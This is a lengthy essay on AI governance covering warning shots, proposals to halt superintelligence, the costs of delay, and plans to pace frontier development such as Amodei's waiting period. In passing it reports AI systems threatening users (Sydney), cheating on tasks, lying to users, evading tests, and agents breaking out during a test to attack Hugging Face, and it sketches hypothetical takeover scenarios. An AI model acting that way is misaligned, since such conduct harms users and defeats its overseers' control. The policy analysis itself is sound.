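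Grace therefore advises people not to act merely because no alarm will ever sound, but to ask whether they would be embarrassed to express concern among their friends, and to correct for that. She also points out that people build fire alarms, and decide in advance, while they are in no danger, how much smoke should set one off and what everyone must do then. For AI, she suggests choosing measurable benchmarks early and getting authorities to agree on the precautions that each one should trigger. Capability thresholds are alarms of this kind. They are measured levels at which a developer must show stated safeguards before going further, though a developer that sets its own thresholds can also move them.

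Grace's account fits the past few years better than Yudkowsky's, because concern about AI has grown gradually. But gradual concern helps only if it grows faster than the danger. In a footnote, Grace says that she is more worried about AI than most people and suspects that the coordinated time to act will come too late. She and Yudkowsky are therefore closer on the practical point than they appear in the rest of her essay.

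### Too weak to convince, too strong to stop

On the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, argue that actual misbehaviour by AI may not serve as a useful warning shot. They say that a system weak enough for people to survive its misbehaviour will look harmless or easy to fix, while one powerful enough to prove the danger may be one that nobody can stop. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the site, notes that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

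Because a warning shot stops short of catastrophe, a sceptic can always reply that nothing terrible happened. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some users. It had no means of carrying out the threats, Microsoft adjusted it, and Sydney became a joke. People could see the episode as an early sign of worse to come or as a bug that engineers had fixed, depending on whether they were already worried about AI.

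People might draw the wrong lesson from even a serious disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, the website argues, AI companies could answer that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a system that can defend against pandemics. The website cites COVID-19 as a precedent. Some biosecurity experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks and research that makes viruses more dangerous. Governments had an obvious occasion to restrict such research after the pandemic, whether or not a leak had caused it, yet in August 2025 the work was continuing around the world with little restriction.

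Some people put more hope in accidents, because engineers can learn from them. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes carefully. *If Anyone Builds It* replies with the example of Apollo 1, whose crew died in a cabin fire in 1967. NASA understood every component, so it could trace the probable causes and change the design. By contrast, when an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside. This is a fair criticism of common practice, but investigators can still learn from an incident they cannot fully explain. For example, they can find out which permissions the system had and which monitors failed.

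The argument assumes that the gap between AI systems too weak to frighten anyone and systems too strong to stop is small, but it may be larger. The botnet takeover that Amodei fears would be hard to dismiss, and most people would survive it. The chance of such a warning depends on how quickly AI systems improve beyond that stage and on whether a misaligned system would reveal itself then or wait until it was stronger.

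### What a useful warning shot needs

Researchers who favour an immediate halt have tried to predict which events would work. In their framework, a successful warning shot must meet eight conditions:

- Likely: the event is plausible, given what people know now.
- Timely: it happens while prevention is still possible.
- Visceral: people feel it, and do not merely read about it.
- Sudden: it happens quickly enough that nobody gets used to it.
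- Unexpected: it contradicts what its audience believed.
- Attributed: people think that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
- Backlash: it makes people hostile to further AI development.
- Response available: a workable policy is ready, with respected people behind it.

A pandemic started with the help of AI would certainly be visceral, but investigators might be unable to attribute it to AI. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and showing that a chatbot helped would be harder than tracing a virus. The culprit could spread the work over several accounts and models, or use a model that no company monitors. A backlash against AI is also doubtful, because governments would want AI to help develop vaccines.

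How much attention a cyberattack gets depends heavily on how much it disrupts everyday life. In 2015 an attack on three Ukrainian electricity companies cut the power to about 230,000 people for a few hours and left little impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. The company stopped its pipeline as a precaution, and drivers in the Southeast queued for petrol. Far more people noticed this attack, even though the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. An AI-driven attack on the same scale might still surprise nobody, since experts have predicted one for years, and the obvious response would be to buy better AI for defence. AI's military successes are even worse warnings, because a general who sees AI win a battle will want more of it.

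AI will probably cause more than one alarming event, which raises the chance that at least one will meet all eight conditions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an event had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each condition and that the chances were independent. It would meet all eight about 17 per cent of the time. With five such events, also independent of each other, the chance that at least one would meet all eight rises to about 60 per cent. Real events are not independent, and each one makes the next less surprising, so the calculation shows only that a long list of conditions does not by itself make it unlikely that some event will meet them all.

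The framework also defines success by its makers' own goal, which is to restrain AI development enough to reduce the risk of extinction. Someone satisfied with mandatory testing, or with the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor propose, would count more events as useful. The framework's makers acknowledge that good policy might come from many smaller steps instead of one shock.

Campaigners for a pause add that the public will misread an event unless somebody has explained the danger beforehand. In a hypothetical case, an AI that controls intensive-care machines decides that several thousand patients would be better off dead. The first hospital reports a power cut and the next a faulty update, while lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have accepted another explanation or lost interest. One campaigner says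 ChatGPT led her to quit her job and campaign for a pause within months, because she had already worked out what a machine that could converse would imply. Most people who tried it had no such theory and just found it useful.

Officials who are prepared for a crisis can also use it to go further than the facts justify. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq and used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to do it, though Iraq was largely unconnected with the attacks. The website argues that a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials were ready to press for one. The example is awkward for this argument because it shows that a well-prepared group can use a shock to push through a bad policy as easily as a good one.

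### How much time an alarm would leave

A warning that persuades everyone can still come too late. Suppose we measure capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and the warning comes three doublings before the real danger. Society then has 12 months to respond if capability doubles every four months, and 21 months if it doubles every seven.

The European Union took much longer to regulate AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, 64 months later. That is long enough for 16 doublings at the faster rate and about nine at the slower one.

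A warning early enough for that process would have to come when models gave almost no cause for alarm, and no government would pass emergency legislation over such models. Suppose the danger begins with models that can do a task that takes a person 160 hours, or about a month of work. Three doublings earlier, models can do 20-hour tasks, which might well worry people. Sixteen doublings earlier, which is 64 months at the faster rate, they can do only tasks that take about nine seconds. At the slower rate, models 64 months before the danger can still do only 17-minute tasks.

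The AI Act is a slow example because it covers far more than frontier models, legislators added the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations, and it gave companies time to adapt. Frightened governments can move faster. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act less than a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. But that law provided funding to speed up American research, and it is easier to fund a race than to agree with a rival to slow one down.

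The example also assumes that capability grows at a steady rate and that people know where the danger begins. If AI starts to speed up its own development, the last three doublings could take much less than a year. A government that had drafted its law before the alarm could spend those 12 months putting it into effect. This is probably the best practical reason to prepare now, even for people who expect a warning shot.

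### Reasons to expect action in time

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has argued with Yudkowsky for years about how suddenly AI will become dangerous, expects smaller failures first. He accepts that people may get only one chance with a system able to overpower them, but thinks they can learn from weaker systems before then. If capability grows fairly smoothly, developers will run many systems that are bad at deceiving or escaping before they run one that is good at it, and people will see some of the weaker systems try and fail. The incidents of 2026 fit this expectation better than the view that AI will behave well until it suddenly takes over.

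Christiano is much less optimistic about how people will respond to the evidence. He thinks there probably won't be a strong consensus that catastrophically risky systems exist until they pose a meaningful risk of extinction every year. He also thinks the world could agree about the risk and still respond in a totally unproductive way. Researchers could study the smaller failures he expects, but his view gives less reason to hope that governments will act on them.

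A more political reason for optimism is that leaders may act out of self-interest. With most earlier hazards, politicians could wait for a disaster because they were unlikely to die in it. An AI that escaped control could kill them along with everyone else, and even a milder failure could take away their power. If they came to believe this, they might treat the danger as they would the threat of war. Governments similarly grasped the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. On this view, the main obstacle is that leaders aren't paying attention or don't understand the danger, and both can change without anyone dying. Mass unemployment might also turn voters against AI, though they could demand protection for jobs without addressing the danger of losing control.

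Critics reply that most people form their beliefs about AI emotionally and change them when something visceral happens to them. One answer is to make the danger vivid through realistic scenarios, films or games, so that people feel it before a disaster happens. The harder problem is that a leader who believes AI could threaten his own power will also see that he could use it against his rivals.

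## The case for stopping development

People who want governments to stop the development of superintelligence generally argue from three premises to a conclusion:

- Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.
- If people lost control of one, they could not undo the failure.
- Nobody can count on a developer to stop alone.
- Governments must therefore stop every developer before any of them succeeds.

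MIRI has turned this argument into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft and a defence of each part.

### How well the premises hold

Hardly anyone in this debate claims to know how to control a superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, starts from this premise in *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025). Scher and colleagues support it with problems developers already face. Engineers can't give a model a goal by editing its weights, users still find prompts that get around safeguards, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts.

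These failures show that current training is unreliable, but not how likely a superintelligence would be to kill everyone. Experts disagree widely about that. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, so most put the chance lower. Scher and colleagues believe the chance is much higher than 10 per cent, but argue that even 10 per cent would justify a halt.

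The usual reply is that researchers may learn to control such systems in time, with AI doing much of the research. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to trust. They concede that the plan might work if developers took far more care than they do now, but call it an irresponsible gamble. The premise is therefore easiest to defend in the milder form that nobody can be confident researchers will learn to control such a system before companies build it.

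The second premise is nearly true by definition. The draft treaty defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody would be left to repair that mistake. Scher and colleagues accept that people could probably survive most other dangers from AI, including mass unemployment and large cyberattacks. Because nobody can say which model will be the first superintelligence, the treaty restricts models that are far less capable. That safety margin accounts for much of what society would give up by stopping.

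Evidence for the third premise is mixed. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Senator Bernie Sanders's office complained in September 2026 that AI companies had promised to pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, but had taken no meaningful steps to back up that promise. Anthropic has since delayed a model, which shows that a company can hold something back. But delaying one product is a much smaller step than leaving the race, and if one company left, its rivals would carry on. In a commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, a signatory of the 2025 statement says the common-sense response is to prevent superintelligence outright instead of expecting the industry to stop.

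The same reasoning applies to countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American halt would leave about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might leave a couple of years.

Even if all three premises are true, a worldwide halt makes sense only if it is less dangerous than the alternatives. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a halt with three other paths: an American government project to win the race, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. They rate the halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium-risk for locking in something bad, such as a permanent authoritarian regime. The halt is the only path they rate as low-risk for loss of control.

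These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and the one for war looks optimistic given the treaty MIRI drafted six months later. Under that treaty, a member state could sabotage computers, seize chips and, as a last resort, bomb data centres to stop a country from building superintelligence. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as a provocation, but a country outside the treaty would have made no such promise and might have nuclear weapons.

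The treaty would also have governments track AI chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That reply only matters if the superintelligence would obey them, which MIRI thinks is unlikely, but it may persuade a reader who worries about concentrated power and doubts MIRI's view.

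### The 2023 letter and what followed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Other AI research could continue, and the signatories wanted more work on making existing systems safe. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly.

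The signatories wanted a pause that others could verify, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter gave no method for verifying it. The letter was also vague about how the pause would end. Systems that followed the new protocols had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and nobody knew whether researchers could reach that standard in six months or would need several years. A signatory could therefore have read the letter as a request for a short break or for something close to an indefinite ban. The institute published detailed policy recommendations only on 12 April, three weeks after the letter.

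No major developer announced the pause the letter called for, and no government imposed a moratorium. That April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he also criticised the letter. In May Google announced that it was already training Gemini, which it released in December. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched xAI in July.

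The politics of AI changed in 2023. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety. The earlier letter calling for a pause may have helped make such statements respectable. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also alarmed people, and their effects are hard to separate from the letter's.

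### The 2025 statement

The one-sentence statement of October 2025 goes much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only once scientists broadly agreed that the work would be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. It doesn't set a date, name an authority or specify how many scientists would make a consensus. Because both conditions must be met, the public could keep the prohibition in force even after scientists had agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely.

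The signatories were politically diverse. Hardin lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the retired admiral Mike Mullen. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, covered the statement in its newsletter, and the Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015. A short text makes such a coalition easier to build because signatories don't have to agree on the details.

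The institute also commissioned a poll of Americans. Hardin reports that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 73 per cent wanted robust regulation. Only 5 per cent supported the unregulated development then under way. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took this to mean that 95 per cent of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't support that, because a person can want regulation and still want the United States to get there first, and others may have had no opinion. The 64 per cent figure is better evidence of public support for the prohibition, though campaigners paid for the poll.

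### MIRI's halt

Barnett and Scher define a halt as a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI. It would last until the field had "justified confidence" that it could resume without risking a catastrophe, which might take decades. They also propose that governments first build an "off switch", the laws, institutions and technical means to halt AI whenever they choose. A government that doubted it would ever want a halt could still support the off switch as a precaution.

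The draft treaty of November 2025 would implement the halt through rules on training, research and chips. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and could use only methods on an approved list, while developers could carry out smaller runs freely. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about three times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. People could go on using existing models, but developers could not train them much further.

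The treaty would restrict AI training more than chip manufacturing. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors tracked the chips, but any factory that couldn't be monitored would have to stop. Scher and colleagues thought destroying existing chips and shutting down the supply chain would give the world more warning if someone cheated, perhaps a decade or more. They chose the less strict version to preserve the benefits of current AI.

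The restrictions on research are the most contentious part. Scher and colleagues call banning research "normally a bad idea" but think a limit on compute would fail without it. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After four years, a model that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and after five it would need less than the level at which developers must get approval. If this continued, governments would eventually have to police ordinary home computers. The ban would cover research that leads towards more capable general AI but allow work on narrower uses, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

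The United States and China would run the treaty through a council that could act only when both agreed. The treaty would have no end date, though its members would review it every three years. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Other countries could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence. Leaving would therefore do little to help a country rejoin the race.

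Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have been solving problems for years, experts agree that their methods work, strong controls on misuse are in place, and a globally monitored project can take development forward. Both members of the council, China and the United States, must agree, so either could prolong the halt long after the other thought it safe to end it. Scher and colleagues call their draft a starting point and say the political will to adopt it doesn't exist yet.

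### The campaign for a ban

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), an essay published in June by the magazine Persuasion, urges the United States to begin by prohibiting superintelligence at home and to work with other countries towards an international prohibition. Miotti argues that governments can monitor AI development now because it needs large industrial facilities. He warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years, and could eventually put superintelligence within reach of terrorists.

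In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The word "another" implies that there has already been at least one. But Miotti's argument about monitoring doesn't depend on whether the incidents of 2026 were warning shots. If monitoring is getting harder, a government that waits for a more convincing incident may no longer be able to enforce a ban by the time it wants one.

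By then, bills in the United States and Britain sought to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Sanders announced his bill on 3 September, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. His bill and its House companion, introduced by Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes), the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is ten times MIRI's limit.

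The main proposals differ a good deal in their terms:

| Proposal | What stops | For how long | Who decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Developers, or governments if developers don't act | The end of the pause, with audited safety protocols in place |
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | No fixed term | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
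| MIRI's halt | Developing and deploying frontier AI | Possibly decades | Governments acting together | Justified confidence that work can safely resume |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, research towards superintelligence, unmonitored chip production | No end date, with a review every three years | The United States and China by consensus | A record of success in alignment, among other conditions |
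| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence, and for a time the most advanced AI | Permanent for superintelligence, temporary for the rest | Congress, then a new federal department | A new law for the ban, and federal safety rules for the pause |

The scope of a permanent ban depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence. According to MeriTalk, a summary of the bill counts any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower bar than MIRI's, and a prosecutor might argue that some existing models already meet it. The definition matters because individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and courts could dissolve companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the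 bill. One of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

The bill has little chance of passing soon. Landes found both versions still in committee after the November elections. They will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so supporters will have to introduce them again. Even if Congress then passed the bill, Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations that his country "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", as quoted in Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

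### What a year's delay costs

The main moral objection to stopping is that people will die who might have lived. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.7 per cent. Suppose that a superintelligence would end all deaths at once if it went well, and kill everyone if it went badly. About 0.7 per cent of the people now alive would then die during a year's delay. For the people now alive as a whole, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of everyone's death by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

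For longer delays, let *r* be the risk of building superintelligence now and *s* the risk of building it after *n* years. Waiting saves lives on balance if

(1 − 0.0073)ⁿ × (1 − *s*) > 1 − *r*

The left side is the share of today's population who survive both the wait and the launch, and the right side is the share who survive an immediate launch. If the risk now is 10 per cent, a one-year delay must reduce it to about 9.3 per cent, and a ten-year delay to about 3 per cent. After about 14 years, more people would die during the wait than the delay could save, even if it removed the risk entirely. The real limit would come sooner, because the death rate among people now alive rises as they age. By this calculation, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, reported in Axios' *First look* (2026), would be about the longest delay that could save lives on balance.

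The calculation therefore supports a short halt more easily than a long one. If the risk is 10 per cent, it doesn't justify a halt lasting decades, which is a problem for MIRI's claim that a 10 per cent risk is enough to justify its plan. If the risk is 50 per cent, a ten-year delay is justified if it lowers the risk to about 46 per cent or less. So anyone who argues for a halt of several decades needs either a high estimate of the risk or a reason to consider more than the lives of people now alive.

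Assuming that AI would end all deaths at once also overstates the harm of delay. New medicines need trials and factories, and some people would still die in accidents. If superintelligence prevented only half of all deaths, the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay would fall to roughly 0.4 percentage points. A halt would also leave existing AI in place, and MIRI's proposed treaty would allow exceptions for medical research, so people would lose only the extra benefit of more advanced systems.

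The sum also leaves out everyone not yet born. Extinction would prevent all future generations from living, and a person who gives those lives much weight will accept a long delay for a small reduction in risk. Many people who give future generations less weight still want their own children to grow old and their societies to survive.

The calculation also omits considerations that favour speed. Other dangers, such as nuclear war, would continue during a halt, and an advanced AI might help reduce them. The calculation assumes that delay makes AI safer, but a badly enforced halt might push research into secret military programmes, where outsiders could not check it.

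### Bostrom's surgery

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* led many people to worry about AI risk, argues against a long halt in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease will. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them.

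Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately, with a chance *x* of killing everyone, would then increase life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so for any risk below about 97 per cent.

This figure is weaker support for accepting almost any danger than it seems, because it compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, and few campaigners for a halt want superintelligence never to exist. It also depends on the enormous gain in lifespan. If people could expect 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33 per cent.

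His models of timing are more useful here because they include safety research that reduces the risk while people wait. In these models, it is usually best to launch as soon as possible if the risk starts low, and to delay if it starts higher, though mostly for less than ten years. The best delay is shorter when safety research is very fast, because it soon removes most of the risk, and also when it is very slow, because it achieves little however long people wait. If the risk is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress, it is best never to launch. A reader who put MIRI's pessimistic estimates into the models could therefore reach a conclusion much like MIRI's.

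Bostrom thinks researchers will learn fastest once they have a system capable of becoming a full AGI, because they can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deployment. He would base the length of the pause on test results, extending it if the system keeps failing. Amodei made a similar point when he complained that the 2023 letter came too early.

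Scher and colleagues think such a late pause is too dangerous. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability, so a developer might pass the safe stopping point without noticing. Once the model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. The model might also speed up AI research, which would make the pause harder to maintain. The attack on Hugging Face gives this objection some weight, because the agents got out during a test and Bostrom's pause would be for testing. His plan is safe only if developers can contain the system while they study it and will keep it contained if the results are bad.

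*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* covers only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom says in the preface that the best timeline overall would also depend on other important factors. In a 2003 paper, he argued that if future generations count equally, even a very long delay can be worthwhile, provided that it makes extinction less likely.

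## The case for slowing down together

Bostrom's plan puts most of the delay after developers have a system capable of full AGI and before they deploy it. Supporters of pacing would spread the delay across development, with developers holding back each new generation of models until safety work catches up. They also want the leading developers to slow down together, because a company that slows alone may only lose its lead to a rival.

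### How pacing differs from a pause

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. By this definition, a pause is the most severe form of pacing, but most people who use the word "pacing" mean something milder than stopping. Amodei, for example, would let training continue as long as companies took enough time to align and safeguard each model and outside evaluators confirmed that they had.

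*The Pacing of the Frontier*, a blog post from August 2026, reprints a car analogy by Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. In it, pausing is stepping on the brakes, while pacing is keeping the brakes in working order and not strapping on a rocket engine, at least until somebody can turn it off. The analogy assumes that the car's present speed is safe. Häggström's driver in the fog is already going too fast, so a promise not to accelerate would not make him safe.

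Amodei's preference for pacing follows from his view of the risk. In his November essay he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks careful training and good safeguards can make the risks very small, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. According to NDTV Profit, he would spend the extra time on four things:

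- better operations, such as closing gaps in monitoring and in the sealed environments where developers test models;
- alignment research;
- interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model;
- testing, since powerful models may learn to evade it.

Researchers could do most of this with existing models during a pause. The case for pacing development rather than pausing it therefore depends on other claims: that the benefits of new models are worth having soon, that rivals would not stop, and that the most informative failures will appear only in models nobody has built yet.

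The idea of slowing down together predates the current alarm about AI. In May 2023, two months after the open letter calling for a pause, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. OpenAI did not say what the rate should be or how anyone would measure it.

### The employees' letter

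In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the automation of AI research. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that 1,134 employees backed it that month, and the count on the statement's website later reached 1,386. Besides Amodei and Pachocki, its backers include Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

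The signatories warn that automated research could push AI capability beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They ask the American government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to pace automated AI research. Signing was not a request for a slowdown, and a person could sign while believing the tools would never be needed.

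The signatories' personal comments under the statement show how much they differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" and says going slower would give people much-needed time. Sutskever says the effort must be international and a bad implementation could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. A fire alarm does something similar. After July, an employee who worried about the pace of research could see that more than a thousand colleagues and competitors had said so in public.

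The signatories know more than outsiders about how much research their models already do, but most also earn their living building those models. In the statement, they made a request of the government but did not commit any company to anything.

### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside experts, called embedded evaluators, roughly the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to this step.

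The next step is for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law hinders this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should start on voluntary standards without waiting for legislation, which takes time.

The last step is to try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. NDTV Profit describes four levels of ambition. Countries might ban the most dangerous uses of AI, such as developing biological weapons, and require safety assessments before release. A more ambitious agreement would limit AI's role in improving itself, and the most ambitious would restrict the pace of development more widely. Amodei thinks agreements on dangerous uses and testing are easier to reach than a global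 slowdown.

Altman agreed that frontier AI development needs pacing and said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, while Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Admitting evaluators is the easiest step for a company to accept because it doesn't by itself slow development.

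### Five principles for a law

The November essay turned part of this plan into an outline for American legislation. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It would have five elements:

- Risk assessment: a company would assess alignment, monitoring and security risks whenever it began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
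- Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Embedded evaluators: every frontier company would have to admit them.
- A speed limit: a significantly more capable model would have to wait before it could help to improve later models.
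- Pacing: a developer could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The proposals improve on rules that apply only at release because they address training and internal use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before a rule about commercial products would have covered them. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the proposals go further than an agreement with Trump in which several companies, including Anthropic, promised to police themselves.

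Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could pass stricter ones (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

### How the waiting period works

Amodei's most original proposal is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement. AI already contributes a good deal to AI research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If each new model immediately starts work on the next, people may have little time to find out what it is like. Under the proposed law, a waiting period would interrupt this process:

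1. A developer finishes training a frontier model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones.
2. For the next 60 to 90 days, the developer may not use that model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.
3. During the wait, people study the new model. Capability research goes on with human labour and older models.
4. When the wait ends, the new model can join the work on its successor.

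Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for each new model that advances the frontier. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, safety and security researchers can use a new model as soon as the company approves it for internal use. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away. For example, suppose a developer's newest model could help build its successor in 120 days, each later generation would take half as long as the one before, and the previous model does research half as fast as the newest one. During a 90-day wait, the previous model does 45 days' worth of the new model's work. The new model then needs another 75 days to finish, so the cycle takes 165 days instead of 120.

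| | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cycle | 120 days | 127 days | 150 days | 165 days |
| Second cycle | 60 days | 67 days | 90 days | 105 days |
| Third cycle | 30 days | 37 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Total | 210 days | 231 days | 300 days | 330 days |

More generally, if the older model works at a fraction *s* of the new one's speed, a wait of *w* days adds (1 − *s*) × *w* days to the cycle. The same delay lengthens a short cycle proportionally more than a long one, so the wait has the most effect when research is speeding up. A 90-day wait makes the first cycle about 38 per cent longer and doubles the length of the third.

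The third cycle also shows a limit of the waiting period. The older model finishes the successor in 60 days, before a 90-day wait is over, so the extra 30 days don't delay it further. The developer would then have an even newer model while people were still studying the last one. The example also assumes that AI sets the pace of research, which makes the waiting period look more effective. If people or a shortage of chips set the pace, switching to an older model would slow research less.

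Lifland has estimated the effect with a much fuller model of AI progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty.

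Lifland also makes what he calls a generous assumption, that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid the wait by making many small upgrades, none of them significant alone. The wording of a law would therefore matter as much as the length of the wait.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

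OpenAI published a rival proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes. They argue that people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

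This is a different worry from misalignment. Someone who expected researchers to solve alignment next year would have no reason to keep MIRI's halt after that, but might still want OpenAI's limits. Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but don't suggest an answer.

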